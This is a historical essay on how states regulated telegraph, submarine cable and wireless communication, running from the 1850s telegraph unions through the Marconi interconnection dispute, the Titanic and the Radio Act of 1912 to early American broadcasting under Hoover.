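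By then a telegram could come under the Stuttgart, Brussels or Berne rules, or several of them in turn, depending on its route. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. The Swiss government said in 1858 that the three texts could be considered identical, while ITU writes of a wide difference between the provisions of the two unions. Both descriptions make sense if procedure and price are considered separately. Procedures had become very similar, but at a conference at Friedrichshafen in October 1858 Austria refused to enlarge the distance zones it used for pricing. Its territory was large, and more zones meant more income from foreign telegrams. The German union did not cut its zones from ten to four until 1863.

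The pressure for a single treaty came from officials who had to apply all three. Louis Curchod, director of the Swiss telegraphs, wrote in 1863 that one European treaty should replace them as soon as possible. Swiss governments had been proposing a general conference since 1854, but politics had been the main obstacle. Austria stayed away from the western union's conference at Turin in 1857 because its host, the Kingdom of Sardinia, wanted Austria's Italian provinces.

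Politics nearly spoiled the final conference as well. In July 1864 France invited the states that had taken part at Brussels and Berne, which left out Austria. *Swiss Specialties*, by Balbi, Fari and colleagues, uses Swiss government papers to show that Curchod suggested adding the states that had been at Friedrichshafen, which would bring in Austria without naming it. The reason was a worry that, without Austria, Switzerland would be at the edge of the new network instead of its centre and would lose income from transit traffic. France agreed to the change that November.

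### Paris, 1865

France had a complete draft ready when the conference opened on 1 March 1865. Each delegation had one vote, whatever its size. The French foreign minister, Edouard Drouyn de Lhuys, proposed leaving the details to a committee of special delegates, most of them the heads of their countries' telegraph services. The committee met sixteen times between 4 March and 11 April, and on 17 May twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention, which created the International Telegraph Union. It took effect on 1 January 1866.

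Of the 63 articles in the convention and its regulations, 52 followed earlier treaties. The members again recognised everyone's right to send international telegrams, promised to protect their secrecy, and kept the power to stop any message that threatened state security, public order or morals. Each state still decided whether private people could write in code. The main change was that a uniform rate between any two countries replaced rates based on distance zones, although Russia and Turkey could charge more for their most distant eastern territories. The members fixed all rates in francs and published them in a table, so clerks no longer had to work out charges from the route.

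The delegates rejected a French proposal for a permanent commission with a member from each state. At the next conference, in Vienna in 1868, Curchod proposed a single agent instead, who would also arbitrate in questions of common interest. The conference approved a permanent bureau at Berne but limited it to collecting information, compiling rates and statistics, and publishing a journal. The Bureau could not punish a member that broke the rules, and the national telegraph administrations remained responsible for applying them.

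### Why the members could agree

Nearly every delegate at Paris represented a state that owned its telegraph network. According to Fari, a state had to run its telegraph publicly to join, so a telegraph director who agreed to a new rate or procedure could order it at home. He didn't have to persuade a private company or get a law passed to force one. Members also gave up little, since the convention did not regulate their domestic services.

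Staying out was costly, because a telegram abroad is worthless unless the neighbouring network will carry it. The clearest financial evidence comes from Switzerland, which lost money on its cheap domestic telegrams and covered the loss with income from carrying other countries' messages in transit. At Paris the Swiss won a rule that clerks must send a telegram by the cheapest route instead of the shortest. Switzerland had the lowest transit charges in Europe, so the rule drew traffic to its lines from neighbours that charged more. Other administrations probably made similar calculations, though few historians have studied them as closely.

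The members then limited this kind of competition. From 1868 a state could lower its rates between conferences only if it did not undercut existing routes. The Rome conference of 1871–72 also let states raise rates by common agreement, and kept the ban on undercutting. Eijking's *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* quotes Fari's description of the union as "an implicit cartel". State ownership made agreement easier partly because the states were also sellers with prices to protect.

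Eijking also objects to accounts that treat the union as a simple answer to a technical need. France wanted a dependable route through Austria and Russia to its new possessions in Asia, and Austria and Prussia were rivals for leadership in Germany. He argues that the delegates could set that rivalry aside because they dealt only with cables, rates and procedures. These interests help explain who came to Paris and when, but they explain less of what the delegates signed, since officials had already worked out most of it in the 1850s. Austria and Prussia went to war in 1866, the year the convention took effect, and both belonged to the union afterwards.

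### Britain outside and inside

France did not invite Britain, which had the only other important network in Europe, because private companies still ran that network. The United States was absent for the same reason. But British companies needed continental lines to complete their messages and had to accept continental terms. When the Electric Telegraph Company planned a cable to Holland, the Dutch government objected to the company laying it, and BT Archives records that the company set up a separate International Telegraph Company to work with the Dutch. By the early 1860s the German union had opened its agreements to British firms.

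The Post Office's takeover in February 1870 removed the obstacle. Britain appears among the contracting states at the Rome conference, which opened on 1 December 1871. *Conférence télégraphique internationale de Rome*, the report in the union's journal, describes how the British government claimed two votes, one for itself and one for India. The other members agreed, and the Dutch delegate reserved the right to ask for the same. Balbi and colleagues write that Britain had already attended the 1865 Paris talks on India's behalf. That looks like a mistake, because the journal describes those talks as purely European and mentions Indian delegates only from Vienna in 1868.

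The Rome conference also instructed the Bureau to separate permanent rules from changeable ones more thoroughly, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*. The result was the St Petersburg convention of 1875, which Fari says remained unaltered until after the First World War. The regulations kept changing, and in London in 1879 the members revised them and began charging by the word. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (London, 1879)* records that they simply annexed the new version to the 1875 convention.

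### Cables under the sea

States took much longer to agree on submarine cables, although the danger to the cables was clear before the first one was in regular use. John Watkins Brett and his brother Jacob laid a line between England and France in 1850, but a French fisherman took it for a new kind of seaweed and cut it. The brothers laid a stronger one in 1851. States did not sign a convention to protect cables until 14 March 1884.

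The telegraph union's delegates at Rome took no decision on a treaty proposed by the American government, under which states would agree before licensing new cables, protect them jointly and treat them as neutral in war. The delegates first refused to discuss it, saying it was a political question beyond their powers. They then took it up out of regard for Cyrus Field, the American cable promoter, who had come from New York to make the case. After hearing him, they only expressed a wish, by eleven votes with nine abstentions, that governments should look into the matter.

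Their refusal was reasonable, because telegraph directors did not have the powers needed to protect cables. Private companies owned most of the cables and had the most to lose when one broke, but the Rome conference let them speak without giving them a vote, so they could not commit anyone to protecting the cables. An administration that ignored the union's rules risked losing its neighbours' traffic, but the fishermen and ships' captains who broke cables were outside the telegraph business and faced no such risk. Only criminal law could reach them, and much of the damage could happen on the high seas, where a state has little authority over foreign ships. Nielsen remarked in 1885 that the cable had just become the first thing that international law protected beyond territorial waters. Neutrality in war was also a matter for foreign ministries and navies.

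Delegates of thirty states eventually met in Paris in 1882 and 1883. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that their governments were still settling the draft in early 1884. The *International Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraphic Cables* lists twenty-six states as parties. They included the United States, which could join because this treaty did not require a state to own its telegraph. According to UNCLOS Debate's *Without being a party to UNCLOS*, each state's main duty was to provide criminal and civil penalties for people who damaged a cable deliberately or through negligence.

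Signing the treaty therefore protected no cables until legislatures had passed those penalties into law. The governments also needed another conference to explain what they had agreed, and Grover Cleveland asked the Senate to approve the resulting declaration in his *Special Message* of January 1887. Congress passed the American law, the Submarine Cable Act, on 29 February 1888, according to legal notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. The convention came into force on 1 May that year, 37 years after the Bretts' second cable.

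## Wireless at sea, 1897 to 1914: the Marconi dispute, the first radio treaties and the Titanic

The telegraph could not reach ships at sea, so they gained more from wireless than almost anyone on land. Guglielmo Marconi set up a wireless company in Britain in 1897. Within a few years it had more stations than any competitor and supplied the British and Italian navies. Its coastal stations refused ordinary messages from ships that carried another maker's equipment. The company gained by turning traffic away, unlike the states that met at Strasbourg in 1852 and Paris in 1865, which had wanted each other's traffic.

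### Marconi's closed network

A shipping line choosing wireless equipment wanted the make that could reach the most stations on shore. Marconi's policy was not to answer ships that used other makers' equipment, so every new Marconi station gave shipping lines another reason to buy from Marconi. If its stations had answered every ship, a line could have bought from a German or American maker and still used the network that Marconi had paid for. Lykkebo's *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, a Danish study of the dispute, describes the policy as part of an attempt to win a worldwide monopoly. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran its own coastal stations and had agreed with the company to use only Marconi equipment and not to communicate with ships that had any other.

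Marconi's representatives defended the policy on the grounds of property rights. John Griggs, a former US attorney general who ran the American Marconi company, told a Senate committee in 1908 that compulsory exchange would be an "enforced partnership" to which Marconi contributed everything and the German manufacturers nothing. The company also believed that some competitors were infringing its patents. But its policy could put other ships at risk. In *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control*, a chapter of a retired captain's history of US Navy radio, Howeth (1963) quotes an admiral's complaint that the operator on the steamer Vaterland had refused information to a government vessel. The vessel was searching for a derelict, an abandoned ship that others might strike.

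The best-known story about these refusals concerns Prince Heinrich, brother of the German emperor Wilhelm II. In 1902 a Marconi coastal station rejected a wireless telegram he tried to send during a voyage, because a competitor had made the ship's equipment. According to the story, the angry emperor then called an international conference. Lykkebo calls this a tale that historians often repeat and writes that it was "supposedly" the occasion for the conference, but does not show that it is false.

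The German official who opened the discussion in Berlin complained about the Lloyd's stations, not about the prince. That doesn't disprove the story, since a host might prefer to leave the emperor's brother out of it. But Germany had enough reason to object even if the story was false. The state backed Telefunken, founded in 1903 to compete with Marconi, and Telefunken would struggle to sell equipment to ships if most coastal stations ignored those ships. Germany also could not rely in wartime on a network owned by a company with British and Italian loyalties.

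### Berlin, 1903

Delegates from nine states met in Berlin from 4 to 13 August 1903. *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, George Neilson's translation of the minutes, sets out their arguments. Germany proposed that coastal stations should accept telegrams to and from ships whatever equipment the ship used. Its chief delegate, Reinhold Sydow, argued that wireless was too young for anyone to know which system was best, so none should have a monopoly. He also wanted rules to limit interference, because no system in use could reliably keep neighbouring stations from disturbing each other.

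John Lamb, a senior official of the British Post Office, replied that nobody yet knew the possibilities and limits of the invention. He also pointed out that the Post Office's telegraph monopoly did not cover wireless messages to foreign countries or to ships outside territorial waters. The government would have to ask Parliament for new powers, and Parliament would be reluctant to harm people who had built a service under the existing law.

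The French delegate, Bordelongue, answered that legislators could change the law to suit new facts and should do so early: "The longer one waits the greater the risk of causing injury". He meant injury to the companies, whose interests would grow as they built more stations. His argument is the entrenchment half of Collingridge's dilemma, made 77 years before Collingridge's book. The other half, ignorance of the harm, did not apply, because the delegates all knew which messages Marconi's stations were refusing and why.

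Seven states signed a Final Protocol, a set of principles for their governments to consider. Under these principles, coastal stations would have to handle ships' telegrams without distinction of system, give priority to calls for help and avoid interfering with other stations as far as possible. Britain and Italy recorded reservations. Italy's contracts with Marconi required it to keep the details of his equipment secret. Britain had suggested letting stations charge extra for messages from ships with a different system, but the other delegates had voted against it.

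### Britain's licensing law and a private letter

Britain soon filled the gap that Lamb had described. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1904 made it an offence to run a wireless station in Britain or on a British ship without a licence from the Postmaster General. Lykkebo calls it the first national law on wireless. The government could now require a company, as a condition of its licence, to accept other companies' messages.

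In August 1904 the Post Office and Marconi made a seven-year agreement in case Britain signed a treaty that required interconnection. If Britain signed, Marconi could charge extra for messages from ships with other equipment. If the treaty did not allow the surcharge, the British government would pay the company instead.

This gave the Post Office a reason to want every country to allow the surcharge. On 2 September Lamb wrote privately to the telegraph administrations of Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Portugal. He told them that Britain accepted compulsory exchange between ships and the shore, and asked whether they would support a temporary higher rate. Most of the replies were evasive. The Danish telegraph director, Niels Rasmussen Meyer, had little to lose because his administration had no wireless stations yet. He offered his support if Britain would back Copenhagen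 as the seat of a planned international wireless bureau, but Lamb declined.

Lykkebo found these letters in the archives and uses them in a dispute about British motives. Some historians, including Daniel Headrick and Jill Hills, argue that Britain supported Marconi's bid for a monopoly because it wanted secure communications for the empire. Elisabeth Bruton argues that the British delegates cared about keeping naval messages secret, not about the company's interests. The letters fit neither view well. The Post Office did not favour the monopoly and had accepted the principle of interconnection by the summer of 1904, but it was still trying to get Marconi a payment because otherwise it would have to pay the company itself.

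### Berlin, 1906

The second conference was due to meet in 1904, but requests for postponement and the Russo-Japanese War delayed it until 3 October 1906. Cuthbert Hall, Marconi's managing director, gained admission as the representative of Montenegro. Opponents of compulsory exchange argued that different makes of equipment could not work well together. The American delegates replied that their navy was using eight systems at once and had tested them for three years with good results.

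Twenty-seven states signed the convention on 3 November. The Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) prints the text. Its main rules were these:

- Coastal and ship stations had to exchange telegrams with each other whatever system they used.
- Every station had to give absolute priority to distress calls from ships and answer them.
- Operators had to avoid disturbing other stations as far as possible.
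- A government could exempt some of its coastal stations from the duty to exchange messages, provided that others in the same region served the public.
- A company could use a new system that was unable to communicate with others, but not one that it had altered for the sole purpose of preventing exchange.

The service regulations also required ship stations to have a government licence. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* notes that the conference gave priority to the SOS signal. The convention required each government to take the necessary measures or propose them to its legislature, so enforcement depended on national law.

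The American delegation also wanted to require ships to exchange messages with each other. Tower, who headed the delegation, reported to Washington that the principal British delegate had warned the Americans that his side would fight them "tooth and nail" (*Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, 1906). Britain later offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans refused any limits. The conference then put the ship-to-ship duty into an optional supplementary agreement. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign it. Lykkebo counts Belgium as a seventh, but the treaty text lists Belgium among the signatories.

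Tower attributed the British refusal to the government's agreements with Marconi, which prevented it from accepting the ship-to-ship rule. Money and secrecy also mattered. Britain proposed the surcharge again, this time as an option for each country, and lost again. In Hansard (1906), the Postmaster General, Sydney Buxton, explains that the delegates had instructions not to accept interconnection without adequate protection for British interests, "naval and commercial". The navy did not want its stations open to everyone, and the exemption for coastal stations met that concern. In their confidential reports, the British delegates noted with some surprise that other countries saw Britain as Marconi's supporter.

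The separate agreement let Britain stay in the main treaty. According to the Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909), Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect.

### The Senate leaves the treaty alone

The United States had pushed harder than any other country for compulsory exchange, but its Senate did not ratify the treaty for more than five years. The country had no law on wireless. *The Origins of Regulation* (Howeth, 1963) describes the number of stations growing rapidly in 1902 and 1903 without any restriction. In 1906 interference around Boston was so bad that the navy had to send a torpedo boat to deliver messages to President Theodore Roosevelt on his yacht.

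The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings from 15 January 1908. Griggs, for Marconi, argued that the treaty violated the Constitution, came too early and reduced the value of the company's patents without compensation. The National Electric Signaling Company, an American competitor, also opposed the treaty because it would damage its own patents. One of its lawyers called the treaty "already out of date before adoption" because its rules were specific to equipment that American inventors had superseded. Government witnesses answered that nobody could say when the technology would settle, so waiting for it to do so would delay a treaty indefinitely. A country could also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

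By the start of February the Republican senators had agreed to leave the treaty in committee. The Electrical World, a trade journal, reported that the Navy would watch how the companies behaved and that the Senate would revive the treaty if they refused distress calls. Roosevelt then asked for a law to protect official messages from interference. Members of Congress introduced three bills, but the session ended without a vote on any of them.

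Howeth blames big business and a Senate that served it. He was a navy man, and the companies had reason to fear the navy's ambitions. In 1906 Admiral Robley Evans, who commanded the Atlantic fleet, recommended that the navy control every coastal station. The Electrical World agreed that the country needed some regulation, but objected that the main Senate bill of 1908 would make the ether "an instrument of warfare" and an appendage of the military in peacetime. The navy was also inconsistent. In 1906 its Bureau of Equipment advised against immediate regulation because it expected one company to win the whole market and thought it could then make arrangements with that company.

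### The Republic and the Wireless Ship Act

Early on 23 January 1909 the liner Republic collided in fog with the Italian steamer Florida off Nantucket, Massachusetts. Flooding stopped the Republic's generators, but its only wireless operator survived and called for help using storage batteries. A Marconi coastal station picked up the call and alerted other ships. Rescuers took about 1,650 people off the two vessels. Howeth (1963) reports in *Achievement of Federal Regulation* that six people from the Republic died.

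This was a focusing event, and within a fortnight newspapers and journals were calling for wireless on passenger ships. Roosevelt asked Congress for a law on 8 February, and a House committee approved a bill by 18 February, but the session ended on 3 March before Congress could pass it. Senator William Frye introduced a similar bill that year, which became law on 24 June 1910. From 1 July 1911, ocean-going passenger ships carrying fifty or more people had to have wireless equipment with a range of at least 100 miles and a skilled operator, unless they sailed between ports less than 200 miles apart.

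Wireless companies supported compulsory equipment because it would increase their sales. The Act also required ships to be willing to communicate with stations that used other systems. Howeth overlooks this provision when he writes that the Act did nothing to compel interconnection. But the Act set no rules for wavelengths, power or hours of work, and it did not require licences for stations. It probably made interference worse by putting more transmitters to sea.

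Congress was considering a broader proposal at the same time. In late 1909 Representative Ernest Roberts of Massachusetts proposed a board of seven to draw up a plan for all American stations, with three members from government departments, three from the companies and one independent scientist. At the hearings in 1910 the National Electric Signaling Company asked "to be let alone", and amateurs feared that the board would legislate them out of existence. A committee approved the resolution by the end of March, but it never passed. According to Howeth, editorial interest in wireless fell after the Ship Act passed, and Congress felt that it had done its duty. The Republic disaster therefore led to a law requiring ships to carry wireless equipment, but may have delayed rules on how wireless was used.

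### 1912 in order

Pressure from abroad finally moved the Senate. In late 1911 the members of the Berlin convention withdrew the American invitation to their next conference, in London, because the United States had not ratified the convention. The failure to ratify was already hurting American ships. David Todd, the head of the navy's Radio Division, told engineers in November 1911 that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships only as a courtesy. The 1910 elections had also weakened the Republicans in Congress.

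Congress was also reconsidering the Ship Act. On 23 November 1911 the steamer Prinz Joachim struck a reef in the Bahamas before dawn. Six shore stations answered its call, but no ship did, because many ships carried only one operator, who slept between about half past one and six in the morning. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, was among the passengers. He pressed for a second operator, and by the spring Congress was studying an amendment.

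| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1912 | Senate committee reopens the Berlin treaty |
| 3 April | Senate approves it, and the invitation to London follows |
| 14–15 April | Titanic strikes an iceberg at night and sinks at 2.20 a.m. |
| 16 April | President Taft meets officials and Marconi representatives about wireless rules |
| 25 May | Taft proclaims the Berlin treaty |
| 4 June | London radio conference opens |
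| 5 July | Delegates sign the London convention |
| 23 July | Congress's amendment of the Ship Act becomes law |
| 13 August | Taft signs the Radio Act |
| 13 December | Radio Act takes effect |

Several of these dates come from White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*. The Senate approved the treaty twelve days before the Titanic sank, so the sinking cannot have caused the approval. The Senate hearing that led to the approval took only a few hours, and only the National Electric Signaling Company objected.

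### What the Titanic changed

More than 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank. Its distress call reached other ships, and without wireless there might have been no survivors. The Carpathia, 58 miles away, heard the call because its operator had stayed up past the end of his shift to listen for news. The Californian was within about 20 miles, but its only operator had gone off duty after 16 hours. Before that he had tried to warn the Titanic about ice, but the Titanic's operator told him to shut up because he was busy with a shore station at Cape Race.

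The American government began to regulate radio before the Titanic sank, although a common account, repeated on the First Amendment website of MTSU, a university in Tennessee, says it began afterwards. Three inspectors had been enforcing the Ship Act of 1910 since 1911. The Radio Act was also on its way. Howeth writes that a Senate subcommittee had reported a licensing bill before the disaster, and he rejects the idea that the Titanic was the compelling reason for the Act. Taft's meeting on 16 April fits this account, since officials had arranged it some time earlier to let the companies argue their case, according to the New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912).

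Committee approval did not guarantee that a bill would become law. The Roberts resolution had also won committee approval, in 1910, and then failed. The 1912 bill had better prospects because the United States had since joined a treaty that it needed laws to carry out, and because the companies' witnesses were more willing to compromise. Congress would therefore probably have passed some licensing law without the Titanic, though perhaps not that summer. The disaster made it very hard to oppose one. The Herald thought that it had "fairly swept off their feet" the opponents of regulation, though the paper ran its own wireless station and stood to benefit from less interference. The Radio Act became law 17 weeks after the sinking.

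The Titanic's effect on the Ship Act is easier to see. The amendment of 23 July required at least two skilled operators and a reserve power supply that could work for four hours, and it extended the law to the Great Lakes. *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931) shows that the amendment also covered cargo steamers, which could use a trained crew member instead of a second operator to help keep a constant watch. Bryan's shipwreck had started the campaign for more operators, and the Republic's batteries had shown the value of reserve power, but Howeth attributes the speed of the final vote to the Titanic disaster.

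Howeth compares the subcommittee's bill with the Radio Act and finds most of the changes minor. Three could be responses to the disaster. The bill had required only naval and military stations to receive distress signals, whereas the Act applied to all stations and gave distress traffic absolute priority. Penalties became heavier, and the limit on amateurs' wavelengths fell from 300 metres to 200. But Howeth doesn't say when legislators made these changes, and the Berlin treaty already required every station to give priority to distress calls. The bill he describes was S. 5334, while the Act carries the later number S. 6412, so senators must have started again with a new bill at some point. If they did so after 15 April, the disaster may have affected the wording more than Howeth suggests.

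### The blame on amateurs

The record does not support the MTSU account's further claim that amateurs on the East Coast made so much noise that nobody could relay the distress signal promptly. Ships in the area heard the Titanic directly, and the first to answer was a German steamer 153 miles away. The complaints in Washington were about the news that followed. On the afternoon of 15 April, well over twelve hours after the Titanic sank, there were still reports that it was steaming to Halifax under its own power. Taft, trying to find out what had happened to his military aide, Archibald Butt, received more than a hundred messages, many of them garbled or unreliable.

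The White Star Line, which owned the Titanic, told the president that it could get no reliable information because of amateurs and the many wireless companies breaking in. The Herald described nearly every station within range transmitting at once, which includes commercial ones. White's website, which reprints the article, adds that Marconi operators blamed amateurs for much of the confusion, although the Marconi company had been the loudest opponent of regulation.

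In *The Book of Radio*, Taussig (1922) gives an amateur's account of the evening after the sinking. When he put on his headphones at eight o'clock, the usual chatter around New York had stopped. Amateurs were listening for the names of survivors, which the cruiser Salem was trying to send to the naval station at Newport through heavy static. A commercial station and an amateur each broke the silence once, and Hudson, a prominent amateur, warned them off. By morning, newspapers could print a full list by combining the navy's record with the fragments amateurs had received.

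This account dates from ten years after the events, and Taussig was hardly neutral. It also starts in the evening, after the false reports had spread, so amateurs may still have added to the noise that afternoon. But none of these accounts names an amateur who sent a false message, and the website's introduction to Taussig's story is probably right to call the blame "perhaps unfair".

Government and industry had wanted to restrict amateurs before the disaster. In 1906 Evans proposed banning private inland stations powerful enough to reach the coast, and in 1909 the Electrical World compared amateurs on the shore to people running amateur lighthouses. The subcommittee's bill would already have confined amateurs to wavelengths below 300 metres. The disaster may explain why the limit was lowered by a further 100 metres, but not the policy of restricting amateurs.

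### What the Radio Act did

The U.S. *Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) made it a crime to operate a transmitter across state lines or at sea without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor (from 1913, the Secretary of Commerce). Operators needed licences too. White attributes these licensing rules to the London convention, but one of the failed bills of 1908 had already required licences for stations. An unlicensed station owner risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. Deliberately interfering with another station carried up to a year in prison, and sending a false distress call carried up to five.

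The Act divided the air by wavelength. Private and commercial stations had to stay at or below 600 metres or above 1,600, which left the band between to government stations. Ships used 300 and 600 metres. Amateurs and other private stations that did no commercial business were limited to wavelengths of 200 metres (1,500 kilohertz) or less and to one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a military station. Lawmakers gave amateurs the short waves, which few others wanted. Where naval and commercial stations were too close together, the naval stations transmitted in the first 15 minutes of each hour and the commercial stations in the remaining 45.

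To reduce interference, the Act also limited how quickly a spark's burst of waves could die away. The logarithmic decrement, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between one wave peak and the next, could not exceed 0.2 per oscillation. Each peak therefore had to be at least about 82 per cent as high as the one before, and a burst took at least 23 oscillations to fade to 1 per cent of its initial height. The limit did not apply to distress signals, and a ship in trouble could tune its transmitter to cause as much interference as possible so that everyone would hear it.

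Shore stations that served ships and the public had to exchange messages with any ship or similar shore station, whatever system each used, and ships had to exchange messages with each other on the same terms. Griggs's company thus lost the freedom under American law to refuse messages from other systems, which it had defended since 1908. John Bottomley, who had represented Marconi at the hearings, said a few months later that the laws were "not ideal" but had made the ocean lanes safer.

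A serious weakness of the Act was that it gave the Secretary no ground for refusing a licence to an American citizen or company that met its conditions. He was to grant licences "upon application therefor". The Act was also unclear about who chose a station's wavelengths. Each licence had to state the wavelengths that the station could use "for the prevention of interference", which suggests that the Secretary would choose them, but another clause required each station to designate its own normal wavelength within the permitted bands. Congress had allocated bands without clearly giving anyone the power to assign frequencies within them.

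Congress had reasons to limit the Secretary's discretion. The subcommittee had rejected two earlier bills partly because they gave executive departments too much power. In 1908 even the United Wireless Company, which supported the Berlin treaty, had warned that an official who could withhold licences could destroy an established business. The Secretary's limited discretion did little harm while most licensed stations were on ships, on the coast or in amateurs' homes, but it became a critical problem in the 1920s, when hundreds of broadcasters wanted the same few wavelengths.

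### London and the convention of 1914

The London conference opened seven weeks after the sinking and spent much of its time on safety. Its new rules required some ships to keep a continuous wireless watch and others to listen at fixed times, during which everyone had to stop transmitting. Ships also had to carry reserve equipment that could work for six hours. A ship in distress would control all transmissions near it, and wireless operators now came directly under the captain's authority. The American delegation had proposed most of these rules.

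The conference also settled the Marconi dispute. According to ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)*, it gave absolute recognition to the freedom to exchange messages, which ended the ship-to-ship exception of 1906. Britain had less to lose by then, because the Post Office's seven-year compensation agreement from 1904 should have run out and the Marconi company had accepted interconnection. The old exception may have mattered in April 1912. The Carpathia, a British ship, reportedly refused information to the Russian steamer Birma, which was coming to help the Titanic, because Birma did not use Marconi equipment. Russia had signed the ship-to-ship agreement, but Britain had not.

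The delegates could regulate how ships used wireless, but they had no authority to make ships carry it. They unanimously asked governments to require it for certain classes of ship and to agree on common rules. A separate conference in London did this in the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, signed on 20 January 1914. Ships on international voyages with fifty or more people on board would have to carry wireless, with some exceptions, and the larger ones would have to keep a continuous watch. The convention also addressed causes of the Titanic's losses unrelated to radio by requiring lifeboat places for everyone on board and setting up a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic.

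The convention was due to take effect in July 1915. The First World War began in August 1914, and the convention never took effect as a whole, although some countries applied parts of it through their own laws.

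## American broadcasting before it had its own law, 1920 to 1927

When broadcasting began, the only law the Commerce Department could apply to it was the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had written for stations that sent messages to each other. For more than five years the department regulated broadcasting under that Act, mostly by persuading station owners to cooperate. Then a company that wanted more hours on the air took a frequency without permission, and the department took the company to court and lost.

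### From one station to five hundred

On the evening of 2 November 1920 Westinghouse, a maker of electrical equipment, broadcast the results of the presidential election from East Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. A local newspaper supplied the figures by telephone. White puts the audience at about 100 receivers, and few people outside the Pittsburgh area noticed. Other stations also sent out returns that night, and some had done so at earlier elections. Westinghouse's station, KDKA, stood out because it went on to broadcast every day, which the company could partly pay for by selling its own receivers.

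The department struggled from the start to fit such a station into the law. The election broadcast went out under a temporary amateur call sign, 8ZZ, probably because officials could not decide what class of licence suited a station that sent entertainment. The first few broadcasting licences gave the station's "normal" wavelength as 600 metres, the standard for ships, although no broadcaster ever used it. They also required the station to be able to communicate with ships on 300 metres, and listed the wavelength on which the public heard it as an additional one.

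In the autumn of 1921 Westinghouse opened three more stations, in Newark, Springfield (Massachusetts) and Chicago, and asked for a special wavelength for them. The department agreed on 360 metres, then gave the same wavelength to other companies. On 1 December 1921 it made the practice a rule. Stations would broadcast "news, concerts, lectures, and such matter" on 360 metres, and crop reports and weather forecasts on 485 metres, as long as they did not interfere with ships. Every station needed a commercial licence, so amateurs had to stop broadcasting to the public in January 1922. Officials called the ban temporary but never lifted it. An applicant for a broadcasting licence needed little more than American citizenship, a transmitter and a qualified operator.

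The rule had a weak legal basis because it was a new clause in the department's own licensing regulations, and Congress had never voted on it. But demand for licences was high, and in mid-1922 the department was issuing about three a day. Radio shops and electrical manufacturers ran the most stations, and newspapers, department stores, universities and churches ran many of the others.

| Date | Broadcasting stations | Authorised for 360 metres | Authorised for 485 metres | Authorised for 400 metres |
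|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 1922 | 67 | 65 | 15 | – |
| 30 June 1922 | 378 | 370 | 71 | – |
| 1 March 1923 | 556 | 524 | 137 | 27 |

The columns add up to more than the number of stations because some stations could use two wavelengths. The 400-metre wavelength was added later.

Nobody counted receivers, since the department licensed only transmitters and would not guess at the number of listeners. An unofficial estimate in mid-1922 was about a million and a half sets. The Census Bureau later reprinted estimates that put the number for that year at only 60,000 households. The gap shows how little anyone knew about the early audience. The same series gives 2.75 million households in 1925, about one in ten, and 6.75 million in 1927, about one in four. The 1930 census, the first to ask about radio, found sets in 12 million homes, or 40 per cent. The later estimates are more believable.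 In early 1927 *The March of Radio*, a column in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, gave the audience as twenty million listeners, or about three people for each household with a set.

### Sharing a wavelength

The department ran its two wavelengths differently. To use 485 metres, a station needed written approval from the head of the Weather Bureau or the Bureau of Markets. The two bureaus also set the broadcast timetable, so stations sending official reports did not interfere with each other. In late 1922 a listener in central Illinois with a good receiver could hear thirteen reports a day from seven stations. The bureaus could set these rules because the reports belonged to them. But changing wavelength in the middle of a programme was awkward for stations that had to do it. Credo Fitch Harris of WHAS recalled that by the time a listener had found the forecast on 485 metres, the station was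 usually back on 360.

Station owners had to divide the time on 360 metres among themselves. Most wanted to broadcast for only a few hours a day or a week, but nearly all wanted the early evening. Westinghouse had expected to have the wavelength to itself around New York, but by the middle of 1922 the department had licensed nine more stations there, and all ten had to negotiate a timetable. In a few places the talks broke down and two stations transmitted at once, so nobody could hear either. Officials normally refused to step in. White writes that the stations looked silly and eventually gave way to public pressure.

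Better receivers soon made it harder for stations to share a wavelength. The crystal sets of 1920 picked up only strong signals, which usually came from nearby, so stations far apart could use 360 metres at the same time. In the early 1920s listeners began buying sets with vacuum tubes, which were thousands of times more sensitive. At night these sets also picked up signals that had bounced off a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere and returned to earth hundreds of miles away. During the day a lower layer absorbed these signals. A station could now ruin evening reception in a distant state, and when two stations used slightly different frequencies, their signals produced a whistle that carried about ten times as far as their programmes did.

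### Hoover's conferences

Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921 and later president, wanted a new radio law. While Congress considered one, he asked the industry to help him write the rules. The first of his four radio conferences brought together government departments and radio groups in Washington in February and April 1922. It recommended setting aside large parts of the band between 200 and 600 metres for broadcasting, banning "direct" advertising and giving the Secretary stronger powers. Congress did not pass a law, and Hoover added only one wavelength, 400 metres, in September 1922, for "Class B" stations, which had to meet technical standards and could not play phonograph records.

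After the new wavelength opened, Hoover called the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*. He wrote that his department could offer no adequate solution until Congress opened the band from 600 to 1,600 metres, which the 1912 Act reserved for the government. A few months later, the department found a great deal of room without using that band. The second conference again asked for more frequencies in March 1923, and by early April the department had announced a plan that took effect on 15 May.

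The plan gave broadcasting the frequencies from 550 to 1,350 kilohertz, spaced 10 kilohertz apart. The 50 lowest frequencies, which had the better range, went to Class B stations using 500 to 1,000 watts. The department divided the country into five zones and gave each at least ten Class B frequencies. Stations in the same area had to be at least 50 kilohertz apart, because an average receiver near two stations could not separate them with a smaller gap. The 31 highest frequencies went to smaller Class A stations. The old 360-metre stations could stay on that wavelength as "Class C", but the department put no new stations there and hoped the existing ones would move. By April 1925 nearly all had.

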